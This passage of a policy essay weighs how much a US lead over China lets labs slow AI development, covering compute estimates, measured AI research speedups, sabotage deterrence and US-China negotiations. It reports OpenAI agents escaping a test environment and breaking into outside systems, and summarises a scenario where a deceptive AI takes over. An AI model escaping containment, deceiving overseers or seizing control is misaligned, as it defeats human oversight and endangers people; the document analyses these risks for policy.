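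One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. Suppose the leading Chinese lab has a quarter of the country's AI compute. A national project with half of the country's compute would be twice as large as that lab. The leading American lab would then have 1.75 times as much compute as its Chinese rival, down from 3.5 times, and would do research only about 1.3 times as fast. A project with all of China's compute would be slightly larger than the American lab. China would have to take those chips away from its businesses and armed forces, which would be a real sacrifice, and American companies could pool their compute as well. But they would probably need a change in the law or an antitrust waiver first, so a government that wants to slow its labs down would be wise to arrange this beforehand.

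He also asks what happens if the United States slows down and export controls fail. I think this is the most serious of the three. If the leading American lab had only twice its Chinese counterpart's compute, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast, and a (the Chinese lab's research speed relative to the American lab's full speed) would rise to about 0.7. With copying at the same rate, the lead would settle at about four months even at full speed, and at less than one month at three-quarter speed. The best reply is that slowing down and export controls belong together, as they do in Amodei's plan, and that a government could return to full speed if the controls stopped working.

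The last objection is that the United States might misjudge its position and let China pull ahead. Its larger supply of chips would help it recover. If American labs can move at full speed and Chinese labs can move at only half speed without anyone to copy, the Americans would make up a two-month deficit in about four months. Until then, they would have far more compute for defense. This is reassuring if nothing decisive can happen in four months, but people who expect an intelligence explosion think something could.

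### The price of ordinary safety rules

Many safety measures don't require slowing to anywhere near half speed. In November 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of that year's main American proposals, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The proposals would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help create weapons of mass destruction.

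The nonprofits METR and Apollo Research already ran similar tests on annual budgets that Alexander put at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same, about 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more he expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, so he raised his estimate to 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

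A tenfold American advantage in compute would then shrink to about 9.8. He estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, so the loss would be three to six days. If he were wrong by a factor of ten and the rules cost 10 percent, the loss would be between two and a half and five weeks. He points out that selling advanced chips freely to China would reduce the American advantage far more.

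He also doubts that the rules would slow the United States relative to China at all. Stronger security keeps out spies as well as containing AI, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. His figures are informal, but they would have to be off by a very large factor for disclosure and testing rules to endanger a seven-month lead.

Pacing uses up more of a lead because its purpose is to slow progress. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, then shift it from improving their models to serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company starts out using 64 percent of its compute to improve capabilities. Capping that share at 15 percent would cut it by more than three quarters and, by the square-root rule, slow research to about half speed.

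Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put something more durable in place.

### When AI speeds up the research

All these calculations assume that AI progresses by the same amount each month, but it now progresses much more in a month than it used to. On Epoch AI's index, the pace of frontier progress rose by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. It has probably risen again since.

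The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

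METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did earlier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Its models may also be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

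METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the present acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The tasks also mostly have clear right answers, and AI may not be improving as quickly at messier work.

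At the pace of 2024 and 2025, a seven-month lead was worth about ten points on Epoch AI's index. If the whole frontier now moves 1.9 times as fast, the same lead is worth about 19 points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But at that speed, a three-month pause gives up as much progress as almost six months brought at the old pace. If the speed doubled again, the same pause would give up nearly a year's worth, and a leader that paused a month too long would fall proportionally further behind.

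How much American labs can slow down depends heavily on whether both countries speed up. If both speed up equally, the calculations in months don't change. If only American labs speed up, they gain room to slow down. For example, if the leader moved at twice the old full speed against the copying follower described earlier, the gap would grow within a year from seven months' worth of progress at the old pace to about 15. American labs could instead halve their new speed and keep the lead they started with.

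The measured gap hasn't grown like that in 2026, which suggests Chinese labs have sped up too, using either their own models or American ones. Some of the difference may be hidden, since METR's figures include models Anthropic hasn't released.

Acceleration also makes it harder to choose when to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in 2026 Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold in July, although METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A leader that plans to save its lead for the most dangerous period could be well into that period before anyone is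 sure it has begun.

How much slowing a lead allows also depends on the form of the slowdown. AI Futures Project points out that a fixed cap on research compute adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when that time is least useful. A rule that lets companies automate research only with models at least nine months old would slow them little at first and much more as AI took over the work. It would also have little effect if rapid self-improvement never came, so people who doubt that it will come would have less reason to oppose the rule.

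### Amodei's year or two

Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Suppose the United States could reach those levels in a year at full speed, the far end of his range for when a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. If China needs no American help, the United States can delay reaching them by at most seven months before China gets there first, a little over half of the one-year minimum he asks for.

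If China copies, the answer depends mainly on a, the speed at which it could progress alone. With a at 0.5, American labs could slow down evenly and take about 28 months to get there before China drew level, a delay of 16 months. With a at 0.9, the delay would be only eight months. With a at 0.3, it would be almost two and a half years, but only if a stayed that low for about three and a half years. More Chinese chips and better Chinese AI would both raise a. All three delays use up the entire lead, so a leader that wanted a margin for error would have to accept a shorter delay.

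AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to gain less time than the most favorable of these calculations suggests, "at most a year or so" if China doesn't join in. It still thinks the extra time would be worth having. In an example with invented but representative figures, good regulation lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Most people would consider that a large improvement, but they would still consider the remaining risk terrible.

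Safety researchers might now get more done each month. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's results to estimate how much faster AI has made Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so to double the overall pace, AI has to make algorithms improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

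If safety research also depends equally on labor and experiments, researchers who work ten times as fast would make progress about three times as fast. A seven-month slowdown could then yield nearly two years of safety research at the old rate, provided that researchers had enough chips and could check their AI systems' work fast enough. Amodei was probably also counting on help from AI when he asked for a year or two, since he argues that today's models make the extra time useful. Kokotajlo, who expects AI to do much of the research, still thinks the work will take more than a year.

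## Whether the leader would slow down and rivals would wait

Estimates of how much time a lead provides assume that the leader would use the time for safety, and that China would do nothing in the meantime except keep developing AI. American companies have already had to decide, on a small scale, whether to use a lead for safety. No country has come close enough to a decisive strategic advantage to test the assumption about China, so the evidence for how it would respond is mostly arguments and statements by Chinese officials.

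### What American companies have held back

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best-known case of a leading company holding back its strongest model. But it delayed sales more than research, because Anthropic's own staff could already use the model.

Restricting a release can still protect a lead. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) uses o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as an example of what a release can reveal. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, which gave Chinese labs less opportunity to distill it, though they could still learn from the announcement what was possible.

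OpenAI held back more in September 2026, but less willingly. It paused training after its agents escaped from a secure test environment, and days later it scrapped the release of its latest model over safety concerns. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Parrack, they had also turned a German software wiki into their own message board, pulled US Census data with access keys they found online, and entered a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia.

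A leading company will evidently pause after a public failure. To use its lead well, it would have to pause earlier, when the warning signs are ambiguous and nobody outside the company has noticed anything. Anthropic's decision to delay its next round of pretraining by at least six weeks comes closest to that, but six weeks is about a quarter of the six-month pause in Amodei's example.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Amodei still says the company would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. But its leaders would now have to make that judgment under commercial pressure, without an earlier promise that committed them to pausing.

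In its November report on staff doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI, Axios also said that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would keep the models away from criminals and make them harder to distill. But it would not slow the frontier much, because the companies could still use the models to help build their successors. It also would not prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, because those agents escaped from OpenAI's own tests.

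### Competitors at home

A lead over China belongs to the country as a whole, and one company cannot use it up by pausing alone. Suppose the best American company is one month ahead of the next American company and seven months ahead of China. If it pauses for three months by itself, it ends up two months behind its competitor, while the national lead shrinks by only one month. If a law makes both companies pause for three months, the best company keeps its one-month lead over its competitor, and the national lead falls to four months.

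This makes domestic competitors the more immediate worry for a company deciding whether to slow down. Arbel and Tokson note that AI labs trade places on the leaderboards every month, so a lab that pauses even briefly can lose first place and some customers with it.

Having several developers also makes it more likely that one of them will make a bad decision. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call this the "unilateralist's curse". If each developer judges for itself what is safe, the least cautious one determines the outcome. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to build on. With five developers who judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 67 percent. Real companies read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so their mistakes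 would overlap and the figure would be lower, but still above 20 percent.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes how a close rival might affect the leader's decision about whether to slow down. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest AI is misaligned and has been deceiving them. The evidence is worrying but not conclusive, and the leading Chinese lab is only about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI.

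The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps going because it fears losing to China, and quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. The AI eventually takes over and kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, brings in outside experts and returns to models that people can understand better. It can do this because the president has given it most of its American competitors' computing power. Even in the better ending, the government has to deal with the domestic race before the leader can use its lead to slow down.

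A story cannot show how likely any of this is, and in September OpenAI did stop when its agents misbehaved. But OpenAI had clear evidence from outside the company. A leader would have to act under harder conditions, like those facing OpenBrain's committee, which has only its own researchers' suspicions.

Governments might be no more cautious than companies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in a close race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. The current US government has declined to slow down its AI companies, and Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner's version of the plan for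 assuming that the US government would treat safety as an important goal once it was ahead.

### What China might do instead of waiting

So far, China does not seem to be rushing toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to reach it first. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, agrees with Chan that Beijing is mostly interested in using AI.

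A government that does not expect superintelligence might let a rival build it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney think the United States could conceivably gain a decisive advantage because China failed to understand what was happening. But American companies announce their plans openly, and China's view could change quickly if AI research visibly accelerated. Relying on Chinese leaders to keep underestimating AI therefore becomes riskier as American AI improves.

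If they did come to expect superintelligence, they might race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this situation with a nuclear standoff. Let V be the value of defeating the enemy, D the damage from retaliation, I the cost of the attempt, and π the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before anyone can fire them. Striking first is worthwhile only if

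V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, victory has to be worth more than 102 when the strike has a 50 percent chance of working, and more than 910 when it has a 10 percent chance. Well-protected nuclear weapons therefore give both sides a strong reason to wait.

In the paper's AI race, waiting does not protect a country. If the winner's AI is aligned with the winner, the winner dominates the other country completely, and if the AI is misaligned, both countries suffer a disaster. Since the country that waits gets almost nothing either way, it has a strong incentive to try to be first.

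That result depends on complete domination. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson point out that many Chinese nuclear systems are not on any network. If China could count on keeping its deterrent, coming second would be much less frightening and waiting would make more sense.

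China could also steal American models, which would be safer than attacking. If the leader had poor security, a rival might therefore wait only because it expected to catch up soon.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would sabotage the leader's project rather than wait. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and his coauthors are Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur. They describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. No state tries, because each expects this response.

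Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully. They could also disrupt its AI development, because frontier AI needs huge, hot data centers that are hard to hide, and most labs have weak security. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers.

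The clearest trigger for sabotage would be what Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do research and development entirely on their own. People who want the leader to use its lead to slow down would probably want it to pause just before or during this stage. The pause might reassure rivals if they could see it, but if the leader paused in secret, they would see only a country close to superintelligence.

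Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that MAIM lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and each step may seem too small to justify a war. A rival might not know how far a project had come. Sabotage might fail or delay the project only briefly, and a country could rebuild or move its data centers. The threat of sabotage may not be credible either. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

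Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. It resembles American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program before it produces a bomb. They also think a vague red line can deter. Nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold.

The problem of gradual progress has since come to look more serious. AI already does much of the work at American labs, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to it, but people still direct the research. If they hand that role to AI gradually, China may never see a clear moment to act. China's best-known response so far has been to copy American models. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill them.

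MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that sabotage prevents superintelligence only if rivals can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, one MIRI researcher thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, while most projections allow months or years. If a recursion took only weeks, a cautious rival would have to strike much earlier, on weaker evidence.

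Other critics doubt that the threat would change a leader's plans. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a RAND argument that a country would lose its AI program by giving in to the threat and would lose little more in an attack, so it might as well continue. They reply that threats could still steer the country toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection.

Wildeford and Delaney write that the leader could instead protect its data centers, conceal how advanced its AI is and promise massive retaliation for any attack. This would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, and they do not think it is obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated MAIM. But it could make the next step in an escalation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would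 remain.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats MAIM as a version of its Threat of Sabotage scenario. It describes the likelihood and stability of such a situation as uncertain, because each side would need to be able to see and damage the other's projects. Still, a leader cannot safely assume that China would leave its data centers alone, and even a modest chance of attack could undermine a plan that needs months of undisturbed safety research.

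### A lead too large or too small

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence also give reason not to race. The case assumes that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, China has good reason to attack an American project before it succeeds.

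Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing either, and the United States would have little reason to hurry.
- The United States might hide its progress. This would be hard, because rivals could monitor the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers.
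- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning. But that would require a close race, in which neither side had time to spare for safety.

A two-year American lead leaves room for a six-month pause but gives China a strong reason to interfere. If the lead is only two months, China may still hope to win, but the leader has almost no time for caution. Better security does not solve this problem, because China has more reason to use force if it cannot steal American models.

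The same premises make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage therefore requires very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a system able to defeat China would let the few people who controlled it overpower everyone else in the United States.

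They conclude that a race is a trust dilemma, like Carlsmith's example of two countries that would each do better to wait if the other did. In one of their own examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of superintelligence if it built it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it thought China's chance was below 10 percent, it would do better to hold back.

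The argument is strong against people who are confident of both premises, but many are not. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 20 percent chance that American superintelligence would be decisive. That may justify spending heavily on their own AI, but it probably doesn't justify attacking a nuclear power. So both sides can have good reason to race without having good reason to go to war.

Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that China would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless is hard to imagine. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be especially likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced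 chips, so an AI race could also make a war there more likely, even if no one planned to attack a data center.

### How a race could end

Marsh lists four ways out of a race: American domination, a handover to AI systems, war and a later deal. Marsh adds that an early handover might make a decisive advantage easier to achieve, and that the two countries would have to negotiate a later deal with more at stake.

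Dominating other countries may be much harder than it sounds. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get the governments it wanted. To impose its values on China without doing unacceptable moral harm, it might need an unprecedented advantage. A country could therefore have the best AI and still need to negotiate.

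That suggests a fifth ending, in which both countries have powerful AI and neither can defeat the other. Mateusz compares it to the Cold War, with proxy wars and displays of strength, and fears that one of these conflicts could escalate into a more destructive war. Neither side would have the safe lead it wanted, and both might have skipped precautions while racing for it.

Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that taking the lead does not end the AI race. Knowledge spreads, so rivals will eventually catch up with a country that stops once it is ahead. To win for good, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy its rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten annihilation so convincingly that its rival submitted permanently. They call an unprovoked attack of this kind a "moral abomination" and think politicians who talk about winning should say whether they mean such an attack.

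Arbel and Tokson's strongest counterexamples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and manufacturing skill. The American lead in chips partly depends on these too, so it may last longer than a lead in models. Arbel and Tokson also accept that recursive self-improvement could make a lead durable, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. METR has since found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, which makes their doubt less reassuring in the short run.

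Supporters of a lead can reply that it doesn't have to end in conquest. The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union. A country with a lead in AI could likewise use it to deter attacks, protect computer systems and negotiate from a stronger position. But deterrence requires only that an attacker expect to lose more than it gains, and a country can often achieve that without being far ahead. The Soviet Union also did not trust American restraint enough to stop working on its own bomb.

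*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who thought it was about to gain a decisive advantage. Even without full trust, a little more confidence that it would not use that advantage against them might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Such reassurance is probably the best answer to Arbel and Tokson, but it becomes harder as the lead grows. Katzke and Futerman observe that Amodei's phrases "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" give China and Russia clear reason to worry.

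### Beijing's answer

Two days after Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by calling for all parties to work together and warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said it was full of measures to contain China.

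*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry cited the plan as further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as White House policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

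Public statements like these are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if the United States were close to superintelligence. They also don't show that those leaders are indifferent to the risks, since the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage them. But Xiang, in objecting to Amodei's plan, described it accurately. Even a Chinese government that feared losing control of AI might refuse to slow down if that meant accepting permanent inferiority.

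Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks the United States and China each want to prevent the other from controlling a technology they depend on. She says the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

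## Whether a lead makes an agreement easier or harder to reach

Many supporters of a lead answer Lee's question by saying that China will cooperate on safety because it is behind. If they are right, widening the lead also makes an agreement easier to reach. But if a lead makes either side less willing to sign, a government that wants both a lead and an agreement has to decide which to put first.

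### The lead as leverage

Anthropic argues in its 2028 paper that the prospects for working with China on safety are best when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities. It also considers a lead necessary for getting favorable terms from authoritarian states. But the engagement it describes is mostly dialogue with Chinese AI experts, which is much easier to arrange than a limit on development. The paper gives no example of a rival agreeing to negotiate because the other side was ahead.

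Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar claim about real negotiations during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He said China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that the two governments planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the strongest models.

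A follower has reason to want such talks, because it might learn how the leader tests its models and would have some say in rules that the leader might otherwise write alone. But Bessent was interpreting Beijing's motives while arguing that the United States had to stay ahead. If he meant that China would see no need to talk if it were leading, the same reasoning should apply to the United States when it leads.

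The lead he was relying on was also modest. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) placed his remark alongside the US government's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The talks in May are therefore some evidence that dialogue is possible with a lead of several months, but no evidence that a lead of 12 to 24 months would produce more of it.

### What each side gets without a deal

Marsh analyzes the problem in terms of each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, which is what it can expect if the talks fail. A government should sign only if the deal is better than that alternative. The alternative here is to keep racing, and a larger American lead makes racing better for the United States and worse for China.

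An example with invented numbers shows how a lead can make an agreement easier or harder to reach. Suppose a race between the United States and China has a 30 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with 0. Otherwise the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. A deal would reduce the risk of disaster to 10 percent and split the benefits two to one in America's favor, so it is worth 60 to the United States and 30 to China.

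| Chance that the US would win a race | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Who prefers the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 35 | 35 | Only the US |
| 75 percent | 52.5 | 17.5 | Both |
| 90 percent | 63 | 7 | Only China |

If the United States has no lead, China refuses the deal because it expects a payoff of 35 from racing and only 30 from signing. A moderate American lead makes China willing to sign. With a large lead, China is still willing, but the United States now expects more from racing than from signing.

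The two countries could change the terms of the deal. It is worth 90 in total and the race only 70, whoever is ahead, so some division always leaves both better off than racing. When the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning, a deal worth 70 to it and 20 to China would satisfy both. A large lead therefore need not prevent an agreement, but China would have to accept worse terms and trust the United States to keep them. Beijing's hostile response to Amodei's September essay suggests that it would resist any deal that left it permanently behind.

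The two sides would also have to agree roughly on who is winning. If the United States puts its chances at 90 percent while China thinks the race is even, the United States will want at least 63 and China at least 35, for a total of 98, which is more than the deal is worth. Such a disagreement is plausible because published estimates of the gap range from weeks to nine months, and labs in both countries may have unreleased models.

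Marsh also worries that making a race safer could reduce the gains from a deal. Suppose a longer lead gives American labs time to be careful, and the risk of disaster in a race falls from 30 to 15 percent. Racing is then worth 85 in total, and a deal adds only 5. This is good news if the risk has really fallen, but a government that overestimates how much its lead protects it may turn down a deal it needs.

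Whether a larger lead helps therefore depends on which country, if either, is reluctant. Marsh thinks it may be useful if the United States wants a deal and China is reluctant, but could backfire if both are already close to signing, or if China wants a deal and the United States doesn't.

### Steps that make the other side nervous

Some ways of building a lead also make each country more afraid of the other. Marsh gives the example of data centers secure enough to keep out a foreign government. They would make it much harder for China to steal American models, but China would also see less of what American labs were doing. Weak security lets a rival learn some of what inspections would reveal. If security were strong and there were no inspections, China would have more reason to fear that the United States was secretly close to superintelligence.

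Preparing to sabotage Chinese data centers is more dangerous. It might give Washington more leverage, but China could respond by hardening its facilities or by attacking first. Marsh is undecided about both preparing for sabotage and securing data centers. A government could reduce the problem with secure data centers by offering inspections as it improved security, but China would probably have to offer them too.

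The early nuclear talks are a discouraging precedent. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. Under this proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its bombs only after the system of control was in place. The Soviet Union refused, because it would have had to accept inspections and stop its own work while the Americans still had their weapons. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had largely caught up. They had many other reasons to distrust each other, but the American monopoly wasn't enough to produce a deal.

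### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that countries well behind the leaders sometimes accept a lesser position. In a July 2022 draft hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to work out when such a bargain is possible.

In one model, two states choose in each period whether to do AI research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. One future discovery will be transformative AI and end the race, but nobody knows which. Under a deal, the follower stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

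Stafford and Trager give an example in which a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a one in ten chance of being the transformative one. After the transformative discovery, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. If the follower is only one discovery behind, it refuses an agreement because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway. Both accept only when the gap is two, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect".

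High stakes make this bargain easier to reach. If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, the follower will sign whatever the size of the gap, but the leader never will, because losing would no longer hurt it enough to justify sharing what it knows.

In other versions of the model, a follower that is far enough behind stops its research even without a deal, if ordinary AI advances bring little benefit. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share its discoveries even with a distant follower to keep it from doing risky research. But if ordinary advances are very valuable, no lead, however large, prevents a race. China's push to use AI throughout its economy and armed forces suggests that it values ordinary advances highly, so it seems unlikely to give up research merely because it is behind.

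The Goldilocks result also requires each discovery to have a fairly low chance of being the transformative one. If transformative AI is very close, the follower has little time to benefit from what the leader shares. By this logic, even a leader whose position is improving could make a mistake by waiting until the last moment to bargain.

The deal would still leave the leader free to build transformative AI alone, and it is closer to Amodei's original entente than to the joint slowdown in Plan A. Stafford and Trager think the deal would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but their model doesn't include spending on safety or a limit that both sides accept. No one can convert a gap of two discoveries into months, so the model cannot show whether the current American lead is too large, too small or about right.

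Stafford and Trager's analysis raises a problem for export controls, because they count refraining from such controls as one way to share technology. Letting the follower use finished AI systems without learning how they work is closer to a payment, which the leading country may stop once the follower can no longer threaten to catch up. Payments can still work in some cases, including a few where sharing fails. But if Chinese leaders reason this way, an offer of medicines and AI services would reassure them less than an offer of technology they could keep.

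The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the idea that a follower needs some leverage. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but many other countries objected to a permanent division between those with bombs and those without. American intelligence had judged several of the objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft to guarantee access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. China is only months behind in AI, so it will probably ask for more than those countries did.

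The deal doesn't always need perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager also tested a version in which the follower can do research in secret. Some deals collapse because the leader expects cheating, but others survive, for example when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very harmful. In those cases, the follower does better by accepting a steady supply of the leader's discoveries than by doing its own research.

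### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results, puts AI seventh of eight.

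The United States and China agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

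The Chinese list includes no limits on the training or capabilities of AI models, no inspections, no promise to slow down and no mention of chips. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the summit was useful because it created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But they disagreed in public about how far to go. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the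 technology to remain under human control.

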